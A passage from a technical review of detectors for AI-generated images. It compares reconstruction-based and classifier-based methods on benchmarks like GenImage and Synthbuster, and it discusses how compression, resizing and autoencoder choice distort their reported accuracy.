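where F is a small Gaussian blur over 3 by 3 pixels. A plain background contributes about equally to both terms and largely cancels. What remains is the error that depends on fine detail, and a low value indicates a generated image.

The subtraction also helps with generated images that are hard to reconstruct. The ten Stable Diffusion 1.4 images with the highest AEROBLADE errors had an average error of 0.029 and an average HFI score of -0.011. Their blurred copies therefore had a higher average error, about 0.040. Blur usually makes an image easier to reconstruct, but here it also moved the image away from what the decoder had produced.

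The next table compares the AP of both detectors, using the second LPIPS layer and the smallest score over four autoencoders. Synthbuster contains images from nine text-to-image generators, with RAISE photographs as the real images.

| Generated images | AEROBLADE | HFI |
|---|---|---|
| GenImage, average of eight generators | 0.935 | 0.977 |
| GenImage, ADM | 0.838 | 0.923 |
| GenImage, VQDM | 0.723 | 0.905 |
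| Synthbuster, average of nine generators | 0.796 | 0.825 |
| Synthbuster, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.968 | 0.999 |
| Synthbuster, Stable Diffusion XL | 0.755 | 0.796 |
| Synthbuster, DALL·E 3 | 0.579 | 0.648 |
| Synthbuster, Firefly | 0.584 | 0.581 |
| Synthbuster, DALL·E 2 | 0.418 | 0.425 |

HFI improves on AEROBLADE when a matching autoencoder is available and often when it is not, but it is close to chance on Firefly and reversed on DALL·E 2. It also performed poorly on faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1, with an AP of 0.536.

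The GenImage figures are harder to interpret. AEROBLADE reached 0.986 on BigGAN, which has no autoencoder, so the decoder cannot explain the result. BigGAN's images in GenImage are only 128 pixels wide, and Choi and colleagues enlarged small images to the size the autoencoder expects. Enlarging an image smooths it, which makes it easy to reconstruct. GenImage's photographs and generated images are also in different file formats, which may have helped both detectors.

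RDD, a 2026 successor by the same group, adds a comparison with a rotated copy of the image. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, explain that rotating a photograph hardly changes its reconstruction error, but rotating a generated image makes it harder to reconstruct, presumably because the rotated image is no longer something the decoder would produce. RDD also measures how well the denoiser restores the latent code. With Stable Diffusion 2's denoiser, this measure was close to chance on unaltered Midjourney images, although they are easy to detect with the matching autoencoder.

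### Comparing two passes

AEDR corrects for plain images by dividing the error of a first pass through the autoencoder by that of a second, as Zhao and colleagues did to tell generated images from training photographs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AEDR*, designed it to decide whether a particular model made an image. If x' is the reconstruction of x and x'' is the reconstruction of x', the score is

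t = ||x - x'||^2 / ||x' - x''||^2

For an image from the model, both passes change the image by about the same amount, so t is close to 1. For other images, the first pass moves the image into the decoder's range and the second changes it much less, so t is well above 1. A complex image has larger errors in both passes, so much of the effect of complexity cancels in the ratio t. AEDR also multiplies t by a measure of how uniform the image is, which raised accuracy for six of eight models and lowered it slightly for the other two.

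Squared error works better than LPIPS here, with 99.4 percent accuracy against 90.7 percent on Stable Diffusion 2.1. AEROBLADE had the opposite result. A likely reason is that squared error depends heavily on image complexity, which makes it a poor score on its own but matters much less in a ratio.

Unlike AEROBLADE, AEDR needs images that the tester knows the model made. It sets its threshold from 500 of them, so the tester has to be able to run the model or obtain its output.

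### Almost the same decoder is not enough

Pandey's test of eight autoencoders on Synthbuster shows how specific the trace is. The test uses 200 images per generator and 200 photographs, with each photograph reduced to the size of its paired generated image. The score is again how little an image's DINOv3 features change when an autoencoder reconstructs it. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2 share an encoder, and version 2's decoder is a fine-tuned copy of version 1's. The table gives the TPR at 5% FPR for four of the eight autoencoders.

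| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1 | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL 0.9 | SDXL 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 16.0% | 95.0% | 41.0% | 15.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 1.5% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 100.0% |
| Midjourney 5 | 41.5% | 91.0% | 42.5% | 23.5% |
| DALL·E 3 | 22.0% | 32.5% | 31.5% | 15.0% |

The two SDXL autoencoders are versions of the same network, and their decoder weights differ by at most 0.042. Version 0.9 detected only 7 percent of SDXL's images, while the other version detected all of them. Pandey had predicted that version 0.9 would match, and looked for the other only after that prediction failed. When the photographs were cropped at full resolution instead of downsized, the matching decoder still worked best for every Stable Diffusion version, but the wrong decoders detected more images than they had with downsized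 photographs.

DALL·E 3 uses the same latent space as Stable Diffusion but a different kind of decoder, which OpenAI has released. Even with this decoder, the method detected only 34.5 percent of the images. The decoder adds noise as it decodes, so it cannot reproduce an image exactly. Pandey suggests that this may explain the weak result but did not test the idea.

Pandey also ran AEROBLADE and got much worse results than Ricker and colleagues or Choi and colleagues reported. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 56.8% of the generated images in GenImage after Pandey saved all files as JPEGs of the same quality. It detected 90% of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 when it used version 1's autoencoder, but only 33% when it used version 2's. It also flagged 48% of slightly blurred photographs as generated, because blur makes photographs easy to reconstruct. The DINOv3 score flagged only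 5.5% of the blurred photographs, but it detected fewer of the generated images (43.6%).

Results for AEROBLADE differ most on Synthbuster. In Pandey's test, it detected 7.0 to 8.5 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 1.3, 1.4 and 2, even though it used their autoencoders and the original files. Choi and colleagues measured average precisions of 0.959 to 0.968 for the same generators. They cropped 512-pixel squares from the full-size photographs, while Pandey shrank the photographs first and scored a crop of at most 256 pixels. These choices probably explain much of the difference. A 2026 audit of such detectors also found that image preparation can reverse their ranking.

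### Autoencoders that lose less

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, a generator from Black Forest Labs, store 16 numbers instead of four for each block of 8 by 8 pixels. Their autoencoders discard less, so they reconstruct photographs better. This should narrow the gap that AEROBLADE relies on.

Demchenko and colleagues tested AEROBLADE, HFI and RDD on 100 images each from Midjourney 5, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and on 100 real photographs from RAISE. Each autoencoder worked best on its own generator's images. The FLUX autoencoder was reliable only for FLUX images, whereas older autoencoders often work to some extent on images from related models.

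Demchenko and colleagues found that taking the minimum error across the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX sometimes did worse than using the best one alone. They suggest this happens because the newer autoencoders give lower errors for all images. As an invented example, suppose Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder gives a photograph an error of 0.020 and a Midjourney image 0.008, while FLUX's gives them 0.006 and 0.005. The minimum for both images then comes from FLUX, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.012 to 0.001. Standardising each autoencoder's errors on real photographs before taking the minimum might help by putting them on the same scale.

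The AEDR experiments directly compare older and newer models, using LatentTracer as the baseline. LatentTracer searches for the latent code that best reproduces an image and uses the remaining error as its score. The table gives the accuracy at separating each model's images from LAION photographs, where guessing gives 50 percent.

| Model | LatentTracer | AEDR |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 89.2% | 98.7% |
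| Stable Diffusion 2 base | 95.1% | 99.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.9% | 99.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 56.0% | 99.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 47.9% | 97.5% |
| FLUX.1 | 50.1% | 97.0% |

For both photographs and generated images, LatentTracer's errors were around 10^-4 with Stable Diffusion 2 base and around 10^-5 with FLUX. It wrongly attributed 477 of 500 photographs to FLUX. However, it had already failed on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, so better autoencoders cannot be the only cause of its failures.

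AEDR's ratio still works on the new models, but slightly less well. It wrongly attributed 25 of 500 photographs to FLUX and 15 to Stable Diffusion 3.5, compared with 1 to 6 for the older Stable Diffusion versions. The gap therefore seems to shrink as autoencoders improve, but a tester with the right autoencoder can still measure it on unaltered images. Telling two new models apart is harder, and with FLUX as the target, AEDR's accuracy against Stable Diffusion XL images was 87.8 percent.

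*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports far worse results for AEROBLADE, with a score of exactly 50.0 on each of ten generators, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to FLUX.2 and GPT Image-2. Identical scores at chance level suggest that the threshold put every image in the same class. They are weak evidence about the new autoencoders, because Ricker and colleagues had measured an AP of 0.994 on Stable Diffusion 2.1.

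Some new generators don't leave the usual decoder trace that this test relies on. *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* includes two examples. Scale-RAE replaces the usual autoencoder with one built on pre-trained visual features, so a tester would need Scale-RAE's own decoder to look for its trace. PixelDiT works directly on pixels and has no autoencoder, so it leaves no decoder trace.

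## Classifiers trained on reconstructed images

AEROBLADE and its successors reduce each reconstruction to one number and compare that number with a threshold. A trained classifier can use much more of the reconstruction. Some methods, such as DIRE and LaRE2, give the classifier the reconstruction or its error as an input, so every image must pass through a diffusion model or an autoencoder before classification. Others reconstruct only the training photographs and label the copies as generated. The classifier must learn to tell a photograph from a nearly identical picture, and the finished detector needs only the image itself.

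### The image, its noise and its reconstruction

Cazenavette, Sud and colleagues, in *FakeInversion* (2024), argue that the error map discards useful information. Their approximate formula for the likelihood, which links it to the inversion error, contains the image, its reconstruction and the recovered noise, so they give the classifier all three:

1. A captioning model describes the image in words, and CLIP turns the caption into numbers that guide the denoiser.
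2. Stable Diffusion's encoder compresses the image, and DDIM inversion carries the code to noise.
3. The DDIM sampler runs back from that noise to a reconstructed code.
4. Stable Diffusion's decoder turns both the noise and the reconstructed code into pictures of the same size as the original.
5. A ResNet-50 receives the three pictures together and estimates whether the original is generated.

One version was trained on 350,000 images from the GAN ProGAN, together with photographs from LSUN. Another was trained on 300,000 Stable Diffusion 1 images and 300,000 LAION photographs.

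Cazenavette and colleagues wanted to test on real and generated images with the same subjects and styles, because a classifier can score well at separating COCO photographs from DALL·E 3's output by flagging digital art. They ran a reverse image search on each generated image and took a similar picture from a web page created before 2021, when text-to-image generators were not yet in wide use. The matched pictures made the test much harder. When they set the threshold of UniversalFakeDetect, an existing detector that uses a linear classifier on CLIP features, to catch 80 percent of DALL·E 3's images, it wrongly flagged 36 percent of ordinary LAION photographs and 80 percent of the matched pictures.

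They also resized every image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and saved it in a lossless format, so that no classifier could use differences in size or file type. Traces of earlier JPEG compression may survive, but resizing weakens them.

FakeInversion's AUROC, averaged over 18 test sets, was 0.798 with the ProGAN training set and 0.759 with the Stable Diffusion training set. The best competing detectors reached 0.623 and 0.697, respectively. The next table compares different inputs to the same network, with AUROCs averaged over 15 text-to-image generators.

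| Input to the classifier | Trained on ProGAN and LSUN | Trained on Stable Diffusion and LAION |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.447 | 0.633 |
| Reconstruction error only | 0.633 | 0.638 |
| Image, noise and reconstruction | 0.739 | 0.763 |

Four of the 15 figures for the reconstruction error are identical in both training conditions, which suggests a copying mistake and makes that row less certain than the others. Still, a classifier that sees only the error map gets an AUROC of about 0.64 when size and file type are matched, far below the near-perfect results that Wang and colleagues first reported for DIRE. The comparison is not exact, because FakeInversion reconstructs images with Stable Diffusion and DIRE uses ADM.

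The three inputs together clearly beat the error alone. The experiment did not add the noise and the reconstruction one at a time, so it is unclear which of them helps. Even with the best average, 0.763, the detector ranks about one in four pairs of a real and a generated image in the wrong order.

### Removing the frequencies that are hard to rebuild

In *FIRE*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of a photograph that causes the reconstruction error. A Fourier transform breaks an image into waves, from slow changes in brightness to the finest grain. When they kept only a middle band of these waves, the result looked much like the photograph's error map. They concluded that diffusion models fail mainly at reconstructing the middle frequencies of real images.

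FIRE removes that band and measures how the error changes. A small network produces two masks for the image's frequencies. One extracts the middle band, x_mid, and the other keeps everything else, giving a filtered image x_f. Both the original and the filtered image pass through the autoencoder R of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which gives two error maps:

D(x) = |R(x) - x|

D(x_f) = |R(x_f) - x_f|

A ResNet-50 takes both maps as input. Removing the band should sharply reduce a photograph's error but change a generated image's error less, because a generated image has little content in that band. HFI follows similar reasoning but uses a fixed blur and no training.

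Because FIRE skips the denoiser, Chu and colleagues could train the masks and the classifier together. The training loss gives a weight of 3/5 to classification mistakes, 1/5 to the difference between x_mid and the error map of the original, and 1/5 to the masks' departure from a preset frequency band. That band runs from 40 to 120, where 128 is the highest frequency a 256-pixel image can hold along either axis. FIRE's "middle" band therefore includes much fine detail, which makes its result easier to reconcile with HFI's.

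The loss term that ties x_mid to the error map matters most. Without it, the AUROC on five newer generators fell from 0.66–0.78 to 0.51–0.56. The choice of band matters less, since one of the four alternatives came within 0.004 to 0.023 of the preset band on every generator.

Chu and colleagues first trained FIRE on 40,000 photographs and 40,000 ADM images from DiffusionForensics, the dataset that Wang and colleagues built for DIRE. FIRE scored 100 percent on average, but a retrained DIRE also reached 98 to 100 percent there, and the two classes differ in file format. FIRE computes its maps directly rather than reading them from saved files, so it avoids the fault that Ricker and colleagues found in DIRE, but the photographs still carry JPEG traces. Chu and colleagues added random JPEG compression to the training images but did not test with matched formats.

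Their other experiment used 10,000 LAION photographs and 10,000 images from either DALL·E 3 or Kandinsky 3. The table gives average AUROCs over DALL·E 3, Kandinsky 3, Midjourney, SDXL and Segmind Vega, a smaller model related to SDXL.

| Detector | Trained on DALL·E 3 | Trained on Kandinsky 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DIRE | 0.524 | 0.504 |
| AEROBLADE (no training) | 0.526 | 0.522 |
| FakeInversion | 0.688 | 0.705 |
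| FIRE | 0.720 | 0.781 |

FIRE did best, but it was far from reliable even on images from the generator it was trained on, scoring 0.783 on DALL·E 3 and 0.865 on Kandinsky 3.

### Reconstructing twice

DIRE's result in that table is hard to reconcile with a very similar experiment by Qi and colleagues, who also trained DIRE on 10,000 LAION photographs and 10,000 Kandinsky 3 images made from Midjourney prompts. On Kandinsky 3, SDXL and Vega, their DIRE was 99.4 to 100 percent accurate, while Chu and colleagues' was 49.6 to 52.1 percent accurate. File format is an obvious possible explanation, because Qi and colleagues kept the photographs as JPEG and the generated images as PNG. The training procedures also differed, so format may not explain the whole gap.

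Qi and colleagues' own detector, DID, uses the second-order difference |x - x'| - |x' - x''|, where x' is the reconstruction of x and x'' is the reconstruction of x'. Let s be the gap between a photograph and the nearest image the model can produce, and let d be the disturbance that a reconstruction adds. The first error is then |s - d| and the second is about |d|. If the disturbance is nearly the same in both rounds and larger than s, subtracting cancels it and leaves approximately s or -s.

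For example, suppose s is 2 at every pixel of a photograph, and d is +5 at half of the pixels and -5 at the others. The first error is then 7 at half of the pixels and 3 at the others, which averages 5. A generated image, with s = 0, has an error of 5 everywhere, so the average error is the same for both images. The second-order difference is -2 or +2 for the photograph and 0 for the generated image. But if the disturbance changes by 2 between the rounds, the generated image also gets values of -2 or +2, and the second-order difference loses its advantage.

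DID's lead over DIRE, about 1.6 percentage points with either LAION training set, may come partly from its threshold. DIRE flags an image when the estimated probability that it was generated exceeds 0.5. DID flags an image when either of its two classifiers exceeds 0.29. Qi and colleagues chose 0.29 to keep the false alarm rate equal to that of a single classifier, but lowering the threshold and letting either classifier decide both increase the number of images flagged. If DIRE's mistakes were mostly missed generated images, flagging more images would improve accuracy even without a better signal. In a later experiment, thresholds of 0.29 and 0.5 gave almost the same accuracy, but both results were above 99 percent, leaving little room for a difference.

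DID also transferred to images from GANs. On bedroom images from three GANs, it averaged 94.4 percent, compared with 92.9 percent for DIRE. DID took 2.46 seconds per image on an Nvidia A800 card, while DIRE took 1.35 seconds.

Qi and colleagues retrained DID with PNG files for both classes to check that it did not depend on the difference between JPEG and PNG. They then tested it on PNG files and on JPEG versions of the same images at two quality settings. The table gives the average accuracy over five newer generators.

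| Test files | Trained on Kandinsky 3 | Trained on SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| PNG | 94.1% | 93.8% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 92.1% | 90.1% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 83.2% | 75.5% |

DID therefore does not depend on file type alone. But it had scored 100 and 99.8 percent on the same five generators with the original mixture of formats, so the change to PNG raised its error rate from almost nothing to about 6 percent. The PNG scores may still be somewhat high, because LAION's pictures come from the web, where JPEG is common, and a PNG file can hold a previously compressed picture. Qi and colleagues did not retrain DIRE on the PNG files, so it is unknown whether the second reconstruction still helps once the formats match.

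### Reconstructions as hard examples

A classifier trained on photographs and ordinary generated images can often separate them by content or style, without learning the traces that a generator leaves. In *DRCT*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this by training seven existing detectors on COCO photographs and Stable Diffusion 1.4 images. The detectors were 96 to 100 percent accurate on new images from the same sources. When the generated images were instead reconstructions of photographs, accuracy fell to between 50 and 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

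DRCT adds such reconstructions to the training set. Stable Diffusion encodes each training image, adds noise, denoises it and decodes the result. The classifier trains on photographs, generated images and reconstructions of both, with only the original photographs labeled as real.

The loss also acts on the classifier's internal features. For a pair of images whose features lie a distance D apart, the contrastive term is

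D^2 if both have the same label

max(0, 1 - D)^2 if they have different labels

A contrastive loss pulls images with the same label together and pushes a photograph away from its own reconstruction until they are at least 1 apart. The total loss weights this term at 0.3 and the ordinary classification loss at 0.7.

Chen and colleagues added these ingredients one at a time to a ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They trained each version on images from COCO and Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested it on images from the eight generators in GenImage.

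| Training images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Photographs and generated images | 69.0% |
| Photographs and their reconstructions | 73.5% |
| Photographs, their reconstructions and generated images | 76.0% |
| The same, plus reconstructions of the generated images | 77.0% |
| The same, plus the contrastive term | 83.5% |

Reconstructed photographs were better training material than ordinary generated images, though the contrastive term contributed more than any single kind of image.

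In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained on GenImage's own Stable Diffusion 1.4 subset. DRCT raised the average accuracy from 75.0 to 82.1 percent for the ConvNeXt and from 79.5 to 89.5 percent for UniversalFakeDetect. The gains were uneven, and the ConvNeXt with DRCT reached only 61.8 percent on ADM and 58.8 percent on BigGAN.

Across 16 generators and variants from the Stable Diffusion family, the ConvNeXt improved from 79.1 to 90.8 percent. It reached 96.6 percent when Stable Diffusion 2 made the reconstructions, but that classifier was also trained on images generated by Stable Diffusion 2, so the better reconstruction model may not explain the whole gain.

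Detection still varied with image content after DRCT training. The ConvNeXt version detected all of SDXL's pictures of toasters but only a quarter of its pictures of apples. Random JPEG compression during training was the main safeguard against reliance on file format, and Chen and colleagues report no test with matched files.

### Photographs paired with their own copies

DRCT's training set still contains generated images with no corresponding photograph. In *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024) left these out and skipped the denoising. They passed 179,257 photographs from COCO and LSUN through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model and trained a ResNet-50 to tell the photographs from their copies. Latent diffusion models use a decoder to produce every image, so a classifier that learns the decoder's traces should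 also recognise images generated from scratch. Producing the copies took less than a tenth of the computation needed to generate the same number of images from scratch.

Rajan and colleagues compared their detector with an earlier one by Riccardo Corvi and colleagues, which was trained with the same network and photographs but with ordinary generated images. The generated images were all 256 by 256 pixels, while most of the COCO photographs were larger. During training, random pieces of the images were cut out and resized to 256 pixels. Pieces of generated images could only be enlarged, while pieces of photographs were often shrunk. Corvi's detector therefore learned to associate traces of shrinking with real images, and when Rajan and colleagues shrank generated images, it soon classified them as real. A copy made by the autoencoder has the same size and content as its photograph, which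 removes this clue.

A stricter version puts each photograph and its copy in the same training batch and crops and alters both in the same way. The table compares this version with Corvi's detector on 3,000 images from each generator and 3,000 real images. It gives the percentage of images each detector classified correctly. For the altered images, Rajan and colleagues applied random JPEG compression, resizing, blur and colour changes.

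| Images | Corvi | Aligned | Corvi, altered images | Aligned, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.5 |
| Stable Diffusion variants | 99.7 | 99.6 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Midjourney | 96.9 | 99.4 | 50.5 | 72.4 |
| Kandinsky | 99.9 | 99.6 | 59.2 | 68.6 |
| Playground | 82.1 | 99.5 | 24.3 | 76.4 |
| PixArt-α | 100 | 100 | 64.4 | 86.1 |
| Latent consistency model | 99.6 | 100 | 58.3 | 91.1 |

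On unaltered images the two detectors perform about equally well except on Playground, whose denoiser is about three times as large as the one that generated Corvi's training images. Rajan and colleagues suggest that their detector is unaffected by this difference because it was never trained on a denoiser's output. On altered images the aligned detector is better throughout, and it also needs less training data. With 1,000 photographs and 1,000 copies, it caught 80.4 percent of generated images at a false positive rate of 5 percent, compared with 46.5 percent for Corvi's method with the same number of training images.

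Rajan and colleagues then trained a detector on 100,000 abstract patterns drawn by short graphics programs instead of photographs, with autoencoder copies of the patterns as the generated class. The detector still identified at least 95 percent of unaltered images from all six groups of generators, but it correctly classified only about 84 percent of real images. The subject of the training images evidently matters less than a clean difference between the classes, although a false alarm rate of about 16 percent would rule this version out for most uses.

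The pairing matches size and content exactly, but not compression history. If a photograph was once saved as WebP, a compressed format common on the web, its copy may lack the WebP traces, and the classifier can take those traces as a sign of a real image. Rajan and colleagues found this fault in their own detector, whose confidence that a Stable Diffusion image was generated fell sharply as they compressed the image as WebP. The detector trained on abstract patterns was much more robust, because they knew how the pattern files had been saved and gave the copies similar JPEG compression.

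The method also depends on the kind of autoencoder that made the copies. The stricter version detected 25.9 percent of 1,950 images from FLUX.1, whose latent code has 16 channels instead of four, while Corvi's detector detected 3.2 percent.

### A classifier without reconstruction

Li and colleagues doubt that a detector needs reconstructions. They regard reconstruction error as a measure of how well an image fits a mixture of Gaussians, so with their detector, FIND, they try to directly teach a classifier the difference in fit between real and generated images.

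During training, FIND makes a copy of each photograph, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 50 on a 0 to 255 scale, and labels the copy as generated, along with the ordinary generated images. The copy has the same content as the photograph, so the classifier cannot use content to tell them apart. Aligned datasets pair images in a similar way, but they make the copy with an autoencoder instead of noise. At test time, the classifier receives the image unchanged.

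Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of GenImage's eight subsets, tested each on all eight generators and averaged the results.

| Detector | Network | Average accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIRE | ResNet-50 | 67.2% | 151.9 ms |
| LaRE2 | ResNet-50 | 79.1% | 50.4 ms |
| FIND | ResNet-50 | 80.1% | |
| FIND | ViT-B/16 | 88.4% | 0.4 ms |

FIND is about 126 times as fast as LaRE2 because it runs only a classifier. Li and colleagues report a relative improvement in accuracy of 11.7 percent over LaRE2, or 9.3 percentage points. Most of that gain comes with a larger network, ViT-B/16. With the same ResNet-50 as LaRE2, FIND is only 1.1 points more accurate.

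The larger network reached 80.6 percent without the noisy copies, so they added 7.8 points. Adding noise to the generated images instead of the photographs lowered the accuracy to 75.0 percent, and using pure noise as extra generated examples lowered it to 76.0 percent.

Li and colleagues take this as support for their theory, but the paper reports no control for GenImage's mixture of JPEG photographs and PNG generated images. Noise this strong would hide most JPEG traces. With FIND, the classifier may therefore learn that a photograph with JPEG traces is real and the same photograph without them is generated, a rule that would work for every generator in GenImage. The 88 percent average suggests that the classifier did not rely on this rule alone, since detecting the file format would give nearly perfect accuracy on this benchmark. Repeating the experiment with all images compressed identically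 would show how much of the gain remains.

Even so, FIND seriously challenges detectors that reconstruct every image. On the same benchmark, a plain classifier with a modern network outperformed DIRE and LaRE2 without reconstruction, even before Li and colleagues added any noise. A new reconstruction method therefore has to be compared with an equally strong classifier that takes only the image as input, as Cazenavette and colleagues did, and the comparison has to use files of the same size and format.

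## How compression, resizing and new generators change the results

A classifier could do well on GenImage, the benchmark behind many of the figures above, by learning file formats and image sizes alone. GenImage takes its photographs from ImageNet, which stores them as JPEG files, mostly at quality 96, while the generated images are PNG files. The photographs come in many sizes, often around 450 pixels on a side, but each generator has one fixed output size: 1,024 pixels for Midjourney, 512 for Stable Diffusion and Wukong (a model that shares Stable Diffusion 1's autoencoder), 256 for ADM, GLIDE and VQDM, and 128 for BigGAN.

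### What classifiers learn from GenImage

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, tested whether classifiers use JPEG compression to tell real images from generated ones. They trained a ResNet-50 on each GenImage subset, then compressed the generated test images at JPEG quality 95, a change few people would notice. Average accuracy across all pairs of training and test generators fell to 53.9 percent, and the classifiers labelled most generated images as real.

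To check whether compression was only destroying the generators' traces, Grommelt and colleagues ran a second test using only photographs, which have no such traces. They tested the classifier trained on Midjourney's images on uncompressed portraits, and it recognised 80.5 percent of them as real. After JPEG compression at quality 95 it recognised 94.8 percent, and at quality 60 all of them. The classifier must therefore have treated JPEG artefacts as a sign of a real image.

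Image size had a similar effect. The classifiers made more mistakes on photographs that were close in size to the generated images they had trained on. The BigGAN classifier, for example, failed mainly on photographs with a side of 100 to 150 pixels.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed both differences from the training data. They kept only photographs saved at quality 96 and compressed the generated images to match. For the three generators with 512-pixel images, they also kept only photographs between 450 and 550 pixels on each side. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over GenImage's eight generators, for a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T transformer.

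| Training images | ResNet-50, original files | ResNet-50, matched files | Swin-T, original files | Swin-T, matched files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.2 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 85.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 71.3 | 83.4 | 74.9 | 86.8 |
| Wukong | 71.6 | 80.9 | 73.2 | 84.8 |

The improvement was unexpected because all the subsets share the format difference, so a classifier that relies on it should transfer well between generators. Grommelt and colleagues suggest that without this shortcut the classifier has to learn traces of generation, which transfer better. However, accuracy fell by about 7 points between Stable Diffusion and Wukong, whose images have the same size, so the original benchmark probably overstated transfer between these two generators.

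The correction did not make the classifiers robust. When the training images were matched for compression but not for size, average accuracy was 67.2 percent on test images compressed at quality 95 and 55.1 percent on those compressed at quality 60.

Dataset flaws can therefore raise published results, as with DIRE's almost perfect scores, or lower them, as with the ordinary classifiers here. Grommelt and colleagues did not retrain any detector that reconstructs images, so their results do not show how much correcting GenImage would change the scores of LaRE2 or DRCT. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) uses a corrected GenImage of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images for its tests.

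Newer benchmarks can have the same kind of fault. Pandey noticed that all 14,863 real images in Chameleon, a collection of images from the web, are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images is. Detectors that resize or crop every image to a fixed square can make little use of this clue. When Pandey gave the generated images the dimensions of real ones, the detectors' scores fell by at most 4 points because the clue was gone, and by 5 to 11 points because of the extra round of resizing and compression.

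### One change at a time

Training-free detectors cannot learn a dataset's flaws, but their results still depend on how the tester prepares the images. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Jingwen Zhou and Mingzhe Wang tested their own simplified AEROBLADE, which uses one autoencoder instead of three, on 800 ImageNet photographs and 700 generated images, 100 from each of seven GenImage generators. They changed one setting at a time. The table gives AUROCs over all seven generators.

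| Network inside LPIPS | Preparation | Original files | JPEG quality 70 | JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Resized to 512 pixels | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| VGG16 | Resized to 512 pixels | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| AlexNet | Cropped only | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| VGG16 | Cropped only | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.694 |

On resized images, replacing AlexNet with VGG16 as the LPIPS network raised the AUROC from 0.740 to 0.825. Many papers claim progress based on smaller gains, so a difference between two papers' results may come from their choice of LPIPS network.

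The resizing rule had little effect on the average with AlexNet, but it changed which generators looked easy to detect. The next table shows AUROCs with VGG16.

| Generator | Image width | Resized to 512 pixels | Cropped only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 128 | 0.911 | 0.528 |
| ADM | 256 | 0.772 | 0.697 |
| GLIDE | 256 | 0.983 | 0.922 |
| VQDM | 256 | 0.649 | 0.664 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 512 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
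| Wukong | 512 | 0.822 | 0.853 |
| Midjourney | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.989 |

BigGAN's AUROC differs by 0.38 between the two rules. Resizing enlarges its images fourfold in each direction, which makes them easy to reconstruct. It shrinks Midjourney's images by half, which disturbs the pixel pattern left by the decoder. Pandey measured the same effect with DINOv3 features, where shrinking Midjourney's images to 256 pixels lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.73. The AUROC for Stable Diffusion's 512-pixel images fell by at most 0.03.

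Stable Diffusion 1.5 was not the easiest generator to detect under either rule, although the test used an autoencoder from its own family. Zhou and Wang conclude that the idea behind AEROBLADE, that an image reconstructs best with the autoencoder that made it, has at most partial support. But they used the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, whose decoder differs from that of version 1.5, and Pandey's tests showed how much of the trace is lost with such a near match. The result of 0.989 on Midjourney, whose images fit the Stable Diffusion 2 decoder, supports the idea. GLIDE has no autoencoder, so its 0.922 does not support the idea, and the score must also respond to something other than the decoder's trace, probably smoothness.

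With AlexNet and resizing, compression seemed to help, as the AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 when the JPEG quality fell to 50. The photographs, unlike the generated images, had already lost detail to JPEG compression, so the new compression affected the two classes differently. Zhou and Wang therefore saved every image at quality 95 before compressing it further. The rise shrank to 0.011, and almost all of it came from BigGAN. Saving at quality 95 changed the overall AUROC by only 0.009 with either network, so the format difference distorted the robustness test much more than the basic result.

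Each figure for a single generator is computed from 100 generated images, so an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.03. The difference between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Wukong is within sampling error, but the changes for BigGAN and Midjourney are far too large to be chance. The audit uses one family of data, tests only JPEG compression, and does not evaluate thresholds.

### RIGID and the strength of the noise

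The second detector in the audit does not reconstruct anything, but its score reversed in a similar way. Zhiyuan He and colleagues proposed it in 2024 under the name RIGID. It adds faint noise to an image and checks how far the image's features move:

score(x) = cos(f(x), f(x + s e))

Here f is the feature network DINOv2, e is Gaussian noise and s its strength, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The assumption is that photographs are more stable, so a low score marks a generated image. Zhou and Wang varied s and measured these AUROCs:

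| Generator | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | 0.848 | 0.815 | 0.553 |
| BigGAN | 0.967 | 0.933 | 0.446 |
| GLIDE | 0.973 | 0.823 | 0.394 |
| Midjourney | 0.787 | 0.589 | 0.341 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.534 | 0.405 | 0.149 |
| VQDM | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.474 |
| Wukong | 0.598 | 0.444 | 0.169 |

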